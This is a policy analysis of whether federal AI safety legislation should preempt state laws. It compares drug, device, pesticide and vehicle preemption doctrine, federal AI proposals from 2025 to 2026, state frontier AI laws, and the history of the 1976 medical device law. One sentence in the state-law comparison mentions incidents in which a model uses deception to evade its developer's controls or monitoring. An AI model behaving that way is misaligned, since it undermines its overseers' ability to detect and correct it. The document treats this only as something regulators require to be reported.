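# Should National AI Safety Rules Displace State Law? The Evidence from Drug, Device and Car Safety Preemption

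## How federal law displaces state law, and what to look for in the record

In the United States, Congress and the states can both make law about the safety of the same product. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when state law conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, lists drugs, medical devices, banking, air travel and car safety among the industries where preemptive federal statutes already shape the rules. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to add artificial intelligence (AI) to that list by replacing state AI laws with one national rule or with no rule at all.

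Most of the arguments on each side are older than AI. Supporters of preemption cite the cost of obeying many different legal regimes and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value the states' freedom to experiment, think state governments answer more directly to voters, and expect state courts to catch dangers that an agency missed. These arguments are partly predictions about what happens after federal law displaces state law. Congress has displaced state law for long enough, and for enough products, that we can check some of those predictions.

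### Express and implied preemption

Congress can explicitly displace state law, which is called express preemption. A common clause forbids states to impose requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and courts apply it strictly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced California's slaughterhouse rules because they went beyond the federal rules, even though slaughterhouses could obey both.

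Preemption is implied when courts infer it, either because federal regulation is so thorough that it fills the whole field, as they have found for nuclear safety, or because state and federal law conflict. The laws conflict if a company cannot obey both, or if the state's law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Adkins and colleagues explain that the Court has found it impossible to obey both even where the company could have asked the federal government for permission to comply, or could have stopped selling the product. An express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption. A state law outside the clause's wording may still be preempted, so readers cannot tell from a bill's preemption clause alone how much state law it will displace.

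The presumption against preemption favors the states, but they cannot depend on it. Under this doctrine, which dates from 1947, courts assume that Congress did not displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". In 2016 the Supreme Court suggested that the presumption does not apply to express preemption clauses, and federal appeals courts have since disagreed about what it meant. In drug cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026), the Court relied on the presumption when it let a suit over a brand-name drug's warnings go ahead, but did not mention it when it barred similar suits over generics.

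McCuskey (2016), in *Body of Preemption*, distinguishes two versions of the presumption against preemption. The first reads the Supremacy Clause to mean that courts should reconcile state and federal law wherever they can. The second assumes that states have traditionally been the main regulators of health. She finds the second too broad historically, since states and the federal government have long shared the regulation of food and drugs, but she would keep it as a tiebreaker for cases where Congress's intent is truly unclear.

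### Why a lawsuit can count as a "requirement"

Preemption can displace two kinds of state law. The first is rules that legislatures and agencies write in advance, such as a reporting deadline or a mandatory label. The second is tort law, which judges have developed case by case. In a tort suit, an injured person sues, usually the maker of a product, and argues that the maker manufactured it badly, designed it badly or left out a warning (a failure-to-warn claim).

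Where Congress bars additional state "requirements", the Supreme Court reads the word to include tort duties unless something in the statute indicates otherwise. A jury's award only orders the company to pay, but to win it the plaintiff must show that state law obliged the maker to do something, such as give a cancer warning. A maker that wants to avoid paying future plaintiffs has to add the warning, much as if a state agency had ordered it. Different statutory wording can lead to a different result. In 2002 the Court held that a boating statute barring any state "law or regulation" that differed from the federal ones did not displace tort claims.

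The most recent application is the Supreme Court's decision in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly approved that label and repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer. The Court held 7–2 that federal pesticide law preempted Durnell's claim.

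Both sides in the case accepted that tort duties are requirements, but they disagreed about what the federal requirement was. Under earlier decisions, a state claim survives if it enforces a duty identical to a federal one (a parallel claim). Justice Jackson, dissenting with Justice Gorsuch, thought Durnell's claim was parallel because federal and Missouri law both forbid pesticide labels that lack a necessary warning. The majority thought this comparison was far too general. In the majority's view, the federal requirement was the specific label that the EPA had approved, and Missouri could not add to it. The majority did not mention the presumption against preemption.

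Other industries will probably invoke the ruling. Hjelmaas notes in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that statutes on food and consumer products contain nearly identical clauses. Congress also tends to copy old preemption clauses into new laws, and courts tend to give the copied words their settled meaning. If a future AI statute borrowed the phrase, courts would probably read "requirements" the same way.

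### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* gives the Clean Air Act as an example: California and Connecticut have set stricter air quality standards than the federal ones, while federal standards override laxer state ones. A federal ceiling is a rule that states may not exceed. Buzbee (2009) describes ceilings as far less common.

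Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argued that federal floors and ceilings are not mirror images. Under a floor, states and courts can still act, so they can correct for a federal standard that was wrong or has become outdated. A ceiling leaves the whole decision to one institution at one time, so he prefers to call it a "unitary federal choice". Agencies and legislatures are slow to revisit their decisions, work from incomplete or old information, and may come to be influenced too much by the firms they regulate. A ceiling therefore requires a good deal of confidence that the single decision was right and will stay right.

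Defenders of ceilings reply that they want a single decision because manufacturers can plan around it. In *Durnell*, the Supreme Court likewise described the ability to sell a product nationwide under one label as important to an efficient market. Some advocates of keeping state law partly agree. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption Part Two* includes the view that uniformity justifies preemption on rare occasions, mostly where states' physical mandates clash or where differing rules would destroy economies of scale. A factory cannot build one car to two incompatible designs, but a company facing different reporting deadlines can meet the shortest one everywhere.

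Buzbee argues that the way institutions are arranged gives us reason to expect trouble from federal ceilings. We need the historical record to tell whether that trouble occurred.

Congress can soften a ceiling with a savings clause, which preserves some state law, often suits for damages. Such a clause worked in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II* (2026), in which a man injured in a highway crash sued the freight broker that had hired the trucking company, alleging that the broker knew of the company's poor safety rating. The statute's preemption clause covered his claim. Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* reports that a unanimous Court nevertheless held that an exception for state authority to regulate motor vehicle safety saved the claim. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*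 adds that all the parties agreed that tort duties are part of that authority. This is the same reasoning as for "requirements", but here it helped the injured person.

A savings clause may also fail to protect a state-law suit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court relied partly on such a clause to hold that a car safety statute did not expressly preempt a suit, but then held that the statute impliedly preempted the same suit.

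### What lawsuits may do besides compensate

Tort claims are meant to compensate injured people, and they may also deter unsafe products. Suppose a design flaw will injure 100 people, each with losses of $200,000, and a quarter of them will sue and win. The company can expect to pay $5 million, so a $3 million fix is worth making on financial grounds alone. Without the lawsuits, the pressure to fix the flaw has to come from the regulator or from the company's concern for its reputation.

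Lawsuits put too little pressure on companies when few victims can trace their injury to the product, and they put pressure on the wrong companies when juries blame a product that did no harm. Roundup shows how hard it can be to tell good deterrence from bad. By the time of the 2026 ruling, after thousands of suits, Monsanto had phased out the glyphosate versions of Roundup for home use. The Court's opinion gives no reason for the change. Even if the suits led to it, the change made home gardeners safer only if glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union think it does not, while the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it in 2015 as a probable carcinogen.

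Lawsuits may also bring out information through discovery. Once a suit gets past its opening stage, the plaintiff's lawyers can compel the company to hand over internal documents and can question its employees under oath. This may show what the company knew and when, including things no regulator thought to ask about. A successful preemption defense can end the suit before discovery happens. The freight broker in *Montgomery*, for instance, asked for judgment on the written claims alone. Discovery also has limits, since many suits settle and courts often let the parties keep documents confidential.

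The justices in *Durnell* disagreed about how much this function matters. Justice Jackson wrote that tort suits push manufacturers to track injuries and keep their warnings up to date. The majority answered that the EPA "does not sit in an information-free silo" because manufacturers must report new evidence of harm or face civil and criminal penalties, the agency can demand more data, and it must review each pesticide every 15 years. Neither side measured how much information had arrived by either route. One of the dissent's examples suggests that agencies sometimes correct themselves. In 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label with no warning that the product could leak, soon decided that the label broke federal law, and penalized Monsanto.

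### One incident under three federal laws

In a hypothetical case, Congress requires AI developers to report a serious incident to a federal agency within 15 days of learning about it, and one state requires a report to its own regulator within 72 hours. A pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to process refills, and on March 1 the developer learns that the agent has doubled a patient's dose. On March 8 the same fault injures a second patient, who lives in the state. The developer reports to both regulators on March 11, meeting the federal deadline but missing the state's by a week. The second patient sues, claiming that the developer designed the agent carelessly and should have warned the pharmacies as soon as it knew of the fault.

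If the federal law is a floor, it displaces none of the state law, so the state can penalize the late report and both of the resident's claims go ahead. The developer can tell the jury that it met the federal deadline. Many states count that as evidence in its favor, but it usually does not end the case. If the state deadline were 30 days, the developer would still have to report within the federal limit of 15 days.

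If the federal law were instead a ceiling, no state could impose any requirement about reporting or warning of AI incidents in addition to or different from the federal ones. The 72-hour rule would be preempted, even though the developer could easily have met both deadlines. The warning claim would probably be preempted too, because a duty to warn pharmacies within days is a requirement about warnings that the federal law does not contain. The design claim would probably survive because it is outside the clause. If Congress had written "any requirement relating to the safety of AI systems", the design claim would likely be preempted as well, leaving the resident with no claim. A parallel claim would not help her, since the developer met the federal deadline.

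Finally, Congress could keep the narrower ceiling and add a savings clause saying that compliance with the federal law does not relieve anyone of tort liability. The law would still preempt the 72-hour rule, but both of the resident's claims would now have a good chance, and a jury could decide that a careful developer would have warned the pharmacies by March 4. After *Geier*, the developer might still win by arguing that Congress chose 15 days to leave time for investigation, and that a verdict against a company for waiting ten days would obstruct that choice.

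### Three questions, and why they are hard to answer

For each product where federal law has displaced state law, we need to find out whether safety changed, whether information about harms changed, and whether uniformity brought the benefits its supporters promised.

Safety is measured as a rate, the number of injuries divided by the number of products in use, but for many products nobody counts how many are in use. Suppose injury reports for an implant rise from 200 to 300 in a year, while the number of patients who have one doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. The injury rate has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, but someone who has only the reports will conclude that the implant is getting more dangerous.

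Information is hard to measure because reporting rules change. When a regulator widens a definition or lets manufacturers send summaries, the number of reports jumps or drops even if nothing changed for patients. A rising number can mean more harm or better reporting, and the same figures are often the main evidence on both. It is even harder to measure what lawsuits would have uncovered, because a suit that ends before discovery produces no documents to count.

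Supporters of uniformity promise lower costs, earlier products or a single national market, often without saying how large the gain should be. To test these promises, researchers would want to compare states where federal law displaced state law with states where it did not. But preemption generally takes effect in all fifty states at once, so there are no unaffected states to use for comparison. Its effects on safety are hard to study for the same reason.

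Researchers can compare the years before and after a legal change, but technology and agency budgets change over the same years. The date of the change may also be unclear. June 2026 is a sharp break for Roundup claims because most courts had allowed them before *Durnell*, but where lower courts had already been dismissing suits, a Supreme Court ruling changes less than it seems to. Researchers can also compare similar products that the law treats differently, such as brand-name and generic drugs, or medical devices that went through the Food and Drug Administration's full review and devices that went through a lighter one. This is probably the best evidence available, but the fully reviewed devices are also the riskiest and would have had a different injury record anyway.

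## Federal AI proposals since 2025 and the state laws they would displace

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that displaces state AI laws, though members have repeatedly proposed one since the spring of 2025. The first proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years and set no federal rule. The three leading proposals now would each create a federal regulator for the most capable models and leave stricter state laws in force.

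The federal proposals would most often displace California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. All three states and the main House drafts count a model as frontier if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### Two failed attempts in 2025

The moratorium began in the House as part of a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, negotiators tried a five-year version before the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the provision.

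The moratorium set no federal standard, so it would have replaced state AI laws with essentially nothing, as Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something*. It exempted only "generally applicable" laws, which cover everyone and do not single out AI. The law of negligence is one example, so most tort suits over AI could probably have continued.

Later drafts keep the exception for general laws, which leaves states with more power than it may seem to. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that they relied on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Even the ten-year moratorium would probably have allowed those suits.

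Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, circulating new preemption language that they hoped to attach to the annual defense authorization bill (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That bill attracts unrelated provisions because Congress nearly always passes it. Congress passed the defense bill without the preemption language. No agreed text emerged, so we cannot say what federal duty, if any, would have replaced the state laws.

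That December, Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a different approach, according to a summary from her office. Frontier developers would have had to write plans for managing catastrophic risk and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In exchange, federal law would have preempted state rules on the same subject. The 2026 House drafts included a similar trade.

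### The executive order and its litigation task force

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which relies on lawsuits and federal funding because a president cannot repeal state laws by order. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband funds. The order puts no safety duty on developers and does not affect tort suits. It has no end date, but any president can revoke it.

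The Justice Department has since supported a challenge to a state AI law in at least one case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its federal lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools. Such a filing lets the government argue in a case without becoming a party to it, but does not displace the ban unless the judge agrees.

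The department also formed a second AI task force in November 2026. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement against misuse of AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The earlier litigation task force was created to challenge state laws.

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, credits the executive order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to roll back or narrow their laws. The dates only partly support this. Colorado had postponed its main AI law in August 2025, four months before the order, and Texas had narrowed its main AI bill before passing it in mid-2025. The threat to funding may still have discouraged other bills, but Dunne acknowledges that it did not stop the frontier laws. New York enacted its law eight days after the order, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

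### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its safety duties would fall mainly on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The draft defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

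Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. They would have 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, large developers would need to hire a federally licensed auditor to check their compliance and judge whether their precautions were adequate.

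In exchange, for three years no state could adopt, keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The clause exempts generally applicable laws and laws about what happens after a model's release. Which state laws it would block therefore depends largely on the definition of development. The draft defines it broadly to include choosing training objectives, fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether the model is safe enough.

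Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice, not just how the legislature labeled it. The Supreme Court took that approach to California's slaughterhouse rules. For example, a state might require companies that offer chatbots to keep them from encouraging self-harm. If a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might treat the requirement as a rule about development, even though the state wrote it as a rule about deployment.

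On this reading, the draft would displace much more than the three frontier laws. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly preempt Colorado's current AI law, some California privacy rules on automated decisions, and a Texas law that, among other things, forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He is unsure about the many state laws on child safety and chatbots. The sponsors described a smaller effect. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws. Roll Call noted that the FAQ also lists a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another California law on watermarks. It added that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

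Tort suits would probably survive. Negligence law is generally applicable, and the clause covers laws and regulations rather than "requirements", wording that helped the plaintiff in the Supreme Court's 2002 boating case. A developer could still argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a particular verdict would obstruct the federal scheme.

The federal duties on transparency, incident reports and audits would also lapse after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress did not renew the law, states would regain their power to regulate at about the time those duties ended. Bullock worries more about the three years themselves, because he expects states would otherwise pass stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny.

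### From ceilings to floors

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption clause after seven weeks of comments, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. They introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that the bill would have prohibited states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The word "new" suggests that existing state frontier AI laws might have stayed in force. The bill would also have let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders against dangerous models, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

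This version would have reduced states' power to make rules but let their attorneys general choose to receive the incident reports that developers filed with the federal government (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

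In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. Reuters obtained the terms from aides and others close to the talks, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized them in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they must design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model's release, the company could challenge that decision in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. "Duty of care" is the basic idea of negligence law, but the senators had published no text, so we cannot tell whether an injured person could sue over a breach or only the government could. We also cannot tell whether the override would expire.

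By December, the leading proposals no longer preempted stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, whose summary she released on November 19, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards for models, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

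The following table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Federal duty on developers | Effect on state law | Tort claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Ceiling for ten years, then five in a later version | Mostly survive |
| Defense bill language, late 2025 | No agreed text | Ceiling | Unclear |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None | Displaces nothing itself; lawsuits and funding threats continue until a president revokes it | Unaffected |
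| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Ceiling on laws about model development; expires after three years, as do the federal duties | Probably survive |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Ceiling on new state duties about catastrophic risk | At risk unless the text protects them |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; government can block releases | Ceiling; no published text | Unclear |
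| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Outside evaluation, without binding safety standards | Floor | Probably survive |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Federal approval before release | Floor | Probably survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government testing and binding standards | Floor | Survive, with new liability for harm to third parties |

The last three displace no stricter state law, so it matters much less whether they expire. These proposals, especially the MONITOR Act, could still lead to implied preemption. If federal officials had reviewed and approved a model, its developer could argue that a state ban on that model, or a jury verdict against its design, obstructed the federal decision.

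None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats will then control Congress, but proposals for a ceiling may well return, since the Senate negotiators wanted one as recently as September.

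### The three frontier laws

State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by Dunne's count. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, found that Republican-led states focused on product safety and Democratic-led states on funding and economic development. The frontier laws are a small part of the state total, but they most closely match what the federal drafts would regulate.

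California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a more demanding bill, SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the controversy over SB 1047 pushed several states away from liability and toward transparency. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish safety frameworks, and developers must report serious incidents to the state. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *Trust but Verify*, companies design and disclose their own precautions because they have most of the technical expertise, and the government checks their claims and collects evidence for later policy.

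The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares all three laws, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency requirements do not guarantee much detail, however. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

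New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The act originally differed from California's law on definitions, duties and penalties, but IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 closely aligned the two laws. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline. It also gave its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, and the state could in theory use that power to require better frameworks than xAI's.

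Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other US jurisdiction required this by law when Illinois acted. Bullock doubts that the requirement will work well by itself. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. No federal statute requires such audits, but Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body on advanced AI, the SI Force, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

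The next table compares the three laws with the federal draft that would have replaced them most directly. It draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis and its *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
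| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, by licensed auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but narrower |
| Ownership filings with the state | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The federal draft also defines incidents differently from the state laws. If it had become law, developers would have had to report some near misses that the state laws do not cover, because the draft does not require actual harm. But the draft omits cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, which the state laws include, so regulators might not have heard about some of those cases.

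### Where the state laws repeat one another and where they conflict

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly repeat one another. A developer that discovers that someone has stolen one of its models has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California, so it can meet every deadline by reporting to all three within 72 hours. In an emergency, it can report to all three within California's 24-hour limit. The developer has to fill in several forms, but no state forbids what another requires.

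Violations could cost more under three laws than under one. A repeat offender that missed all three deadlines might owe up to $1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states, or $7 million in total. Under the June federal draft, the same company could owe $1 million for each day of delay, which would also reach $7 million after a week. The state total could be higher if a state found several violations in one incident.

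States could also reduce the duplication themselves. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan 2026) suggests that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports securely with other states. New state bills may mostly repeat existing duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples.

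Colorado's 2024 law instead covered "consequential decisions", such as whether a person gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. It required companies that developed or used AI systems for these decisions to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Only the state attorney general could enforce it. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business.

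The federal government kept using Colorado's old law as an example. The executive order claimed that the law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. Another federal proposal, in July 2026, named the law even though Colorado had repealed it by then, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The dispute is between state law and federal policy, and it does not show that Colorado's rules were incompatible with another state's.

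Colorado's law barely overlaps with the frontier laws. A bank that uses a small model to screen loan applications may have duties in Colorado but none under the frontier laws, which apply to models trained with far more computing power. Colorado's law overlaps more with California's privacy rules on automated decisions. A lender with customers in both states has to work out two sets of duties for similar decisions, and unlike with reporting deadlines, it may not be obvious which set is stricter.

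State laws would be more likely to conflict if states began to regulate how companies build models. Newsom proposed a step in that direction on November 18, 2026. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reports that his plan includes baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, emergency power to shut AI down and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Incompatible training standards would be like incompatible car design standards, because a developer usually cannot train a separate frontier model for each state and might have to withhold its model from one of them.

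The June federal draft would almost certainly have preempted Newsom's cap for three years, because the cap governs development. His shutdown power might have survived for models already in public use, because there it would govern what happens after release. Under the December proposals, California could probably enact both.

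## The 1976 medical device law and the state rules it displaced

In 1976 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate the safety of medical devices and, in the same law, barred states from adding their own safety rules. California had required state approval of new devices since 1970. The 1976 Congress was dealing with state regulation, as Congress is now with AI, although most later disputes over device preemption have been about lawsuits.

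### Devices before 1976

Federal law first covered devices in 1938. The FDA could go to court against a device already on sale if its maker had labeled it falsely or produced it in unsanitary conditions. Makers did not have to show that a device was safe or effective before selling it. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975) describes how slow this process was. The FDA needed five years and about half a million dollars to get rid of the Relaxicisor, a weight-loss gadget that sent electric shocks through the muscles. It first seized a heat machine called the Diapulse in 1965 and did not win an injunction against the manufacturer until 1972.

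Drugs needed approval but devices did not, so the FDA began to classify some devices as drugs after two court rulings in the late 1960s. An intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive placed in the womb, counted as a drug if it contained a drug or trace metals. Other IUDs needed no approval, and one Army doctor told the Senate committee that he could have made an IUD out of a paper clip.

About two million American women used the Dalkon Shield, an IUD introduced in 1970, before its dangers became widely known. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court linked it to serious infections, several deaths and a large number of pregnancies. At a Senate hearing in January 1975, every witness, including the head of the FDA, testified that a device law could have prevented many of the deaths. They may well have been right, but a review before sale catches only harms that appear in the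 maker's tests.

People still disagree about what the Dalkon Shield showed about lawsuits. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* (Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues, 2026) reports that women filed more than 200,000 claims, that the company went bankrupt, and that most victims received only about $750 to $2,000. The bankruptcy came in 1985, so it cannot have influenced the 1976 law. In *Preemption and Regulatory Failure* (2005), Vladeck argues that lawsuits exposed the failures of the Dalkon Shield and other devices, and that victims had no other source of compensation. Vladeck had spent 25 years at a public interest law firm that argued against preemption in court. Both accounts could be true, since lawsuits can expose a danger and still compensate its victims poorly.

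The best-known figures on device injuries came from a committee that the Nixon administration set up in 1969 under Theodore Cooper, director of the government's heart research institute. The Cooper Committee searched the scientific literature and found about 10,000 injuries over ten years. *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (O'Reilly, 2019) quotes the House report, which says 751 of them were fatal. The Senate report gives 731 deaths, including 512 from heart valves and 89 from pacemakers. IUDs accounted for 8,000 of the injuries but only 10 deaths.

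The committee's count showed that devices were hurting people, but we cannot use it as a baseline for judging the 1976 law. Doctors do not publish most of the injuries they see, and the figures do not include how many patients had each device. Many heart valve patients would have died sooner without the valve. The committee reported in September 1970, so its count can include few if any injuries from the Dalkon Shield.

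### What Congress enacted

President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on May 28, 1976. The law sorts devices into three classes according to how much regulation they need:

- Class I devices, such as incontinence diapers, need only general controls, which include registration, honest labeling and good manufacturing practice.
- Class II devices also have to meet performance standards.
- Class III covers devices that support life, help prevent serious harm to health or may pose an unreasonable risk, where general controls and standards are not enough. They need premarket approval (PMA), the FDA's full review of safety and effectiveness.

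A new device automatically went into class III unless it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A maker that claimed equivalence notified the FDA under section 510(k) of the amended act, a route that became known as 510(k) clearance. At first, this route involved barely any review. O'Reilly, who helped negotiate the law for the device industry, recalls that a maker could start selling if the FDA did not act within 90 days. Peter Barton Hutt, who helped write the law as the FDA's chief counsel, said that the FDA had no authority to approve these notices until 1990, according to a summary of his talk in the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010).

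Devices already on the market could stay there until the FDA called for a review, and Congress set no deadline for that. Manufacturers therefore benefited if a device counted as already on the market. O'Reilly worked for Procter & Gamble, which rushed a few cases of hospital gowns and drapes from Memphis to a customer just over the state line in Mississippi so that the products would count as already sold between states.

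Congress then failed to provide the money the negotiators had expected. According to O'Reilly, the FDA intensely scrutinized only ten of the 1,200 class III devices between 1976 and 1990, and the standards for classifying devices were not all in place until about 1988.

The preemption clause took effect immediately. Under 21 U.S.C. § 360k(a), no state may "establish or continue in effect" a device requirement that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for that device if the state requirement concerns safety, effectiveness or another matter that the federal requirement covers.

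The FDA read this ceiling fairly narrowly. Under its *Exemptions from Federal Preemption of State and Local Medical Device Requirements* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1978), federal law displaces a state requirement only if a specific federal requirement applies to that device. A state's durability test for pacemaker wires, for example, would stand if the FDA had no specific requirement for the wires, but federal law would displace it if the FDA later adopted a different test. States could also keep general laws such as electrical codes, license the people who use or sell devices, and enforce rules substantially identical to the federal ones.

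On this reading, a slow FDA left states more room, because a state rule could stay in force until a federal one replaced it. The Senate's version of the clause applied to any state "standard or regulation" that was not identical to the federal one. The final law instead applies to any "requirement", which the Supreme Court later held to include many tort claims over devices that had gone through full review. The drafters may not have foreseen this effect. O'Reilly says the industry's negotiators had given no real thought to product liability.

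### How a state could keep a stricter rule

Section 360k(b) lets the FDA exempt a state's rule from preemption, at the state's request, if the rule is more stringent than the federal one, or if compelling local conditions require the rule and a device can comply with it without breaking federal law. The Senate's bill would have been harder on states, requiring a rule to be stricter, to be necessary because of local conditions, and not to burden interstate commerce unduly.

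Even if a state's rule meets one of these grounds, FDA rules require the commissioner to refuse an exemption that would not serve public health, taking into account how much the exemption might hamper trade between states. The FDA can therefore accept that a state's rule is stricter and still refuse to let the state keep it.

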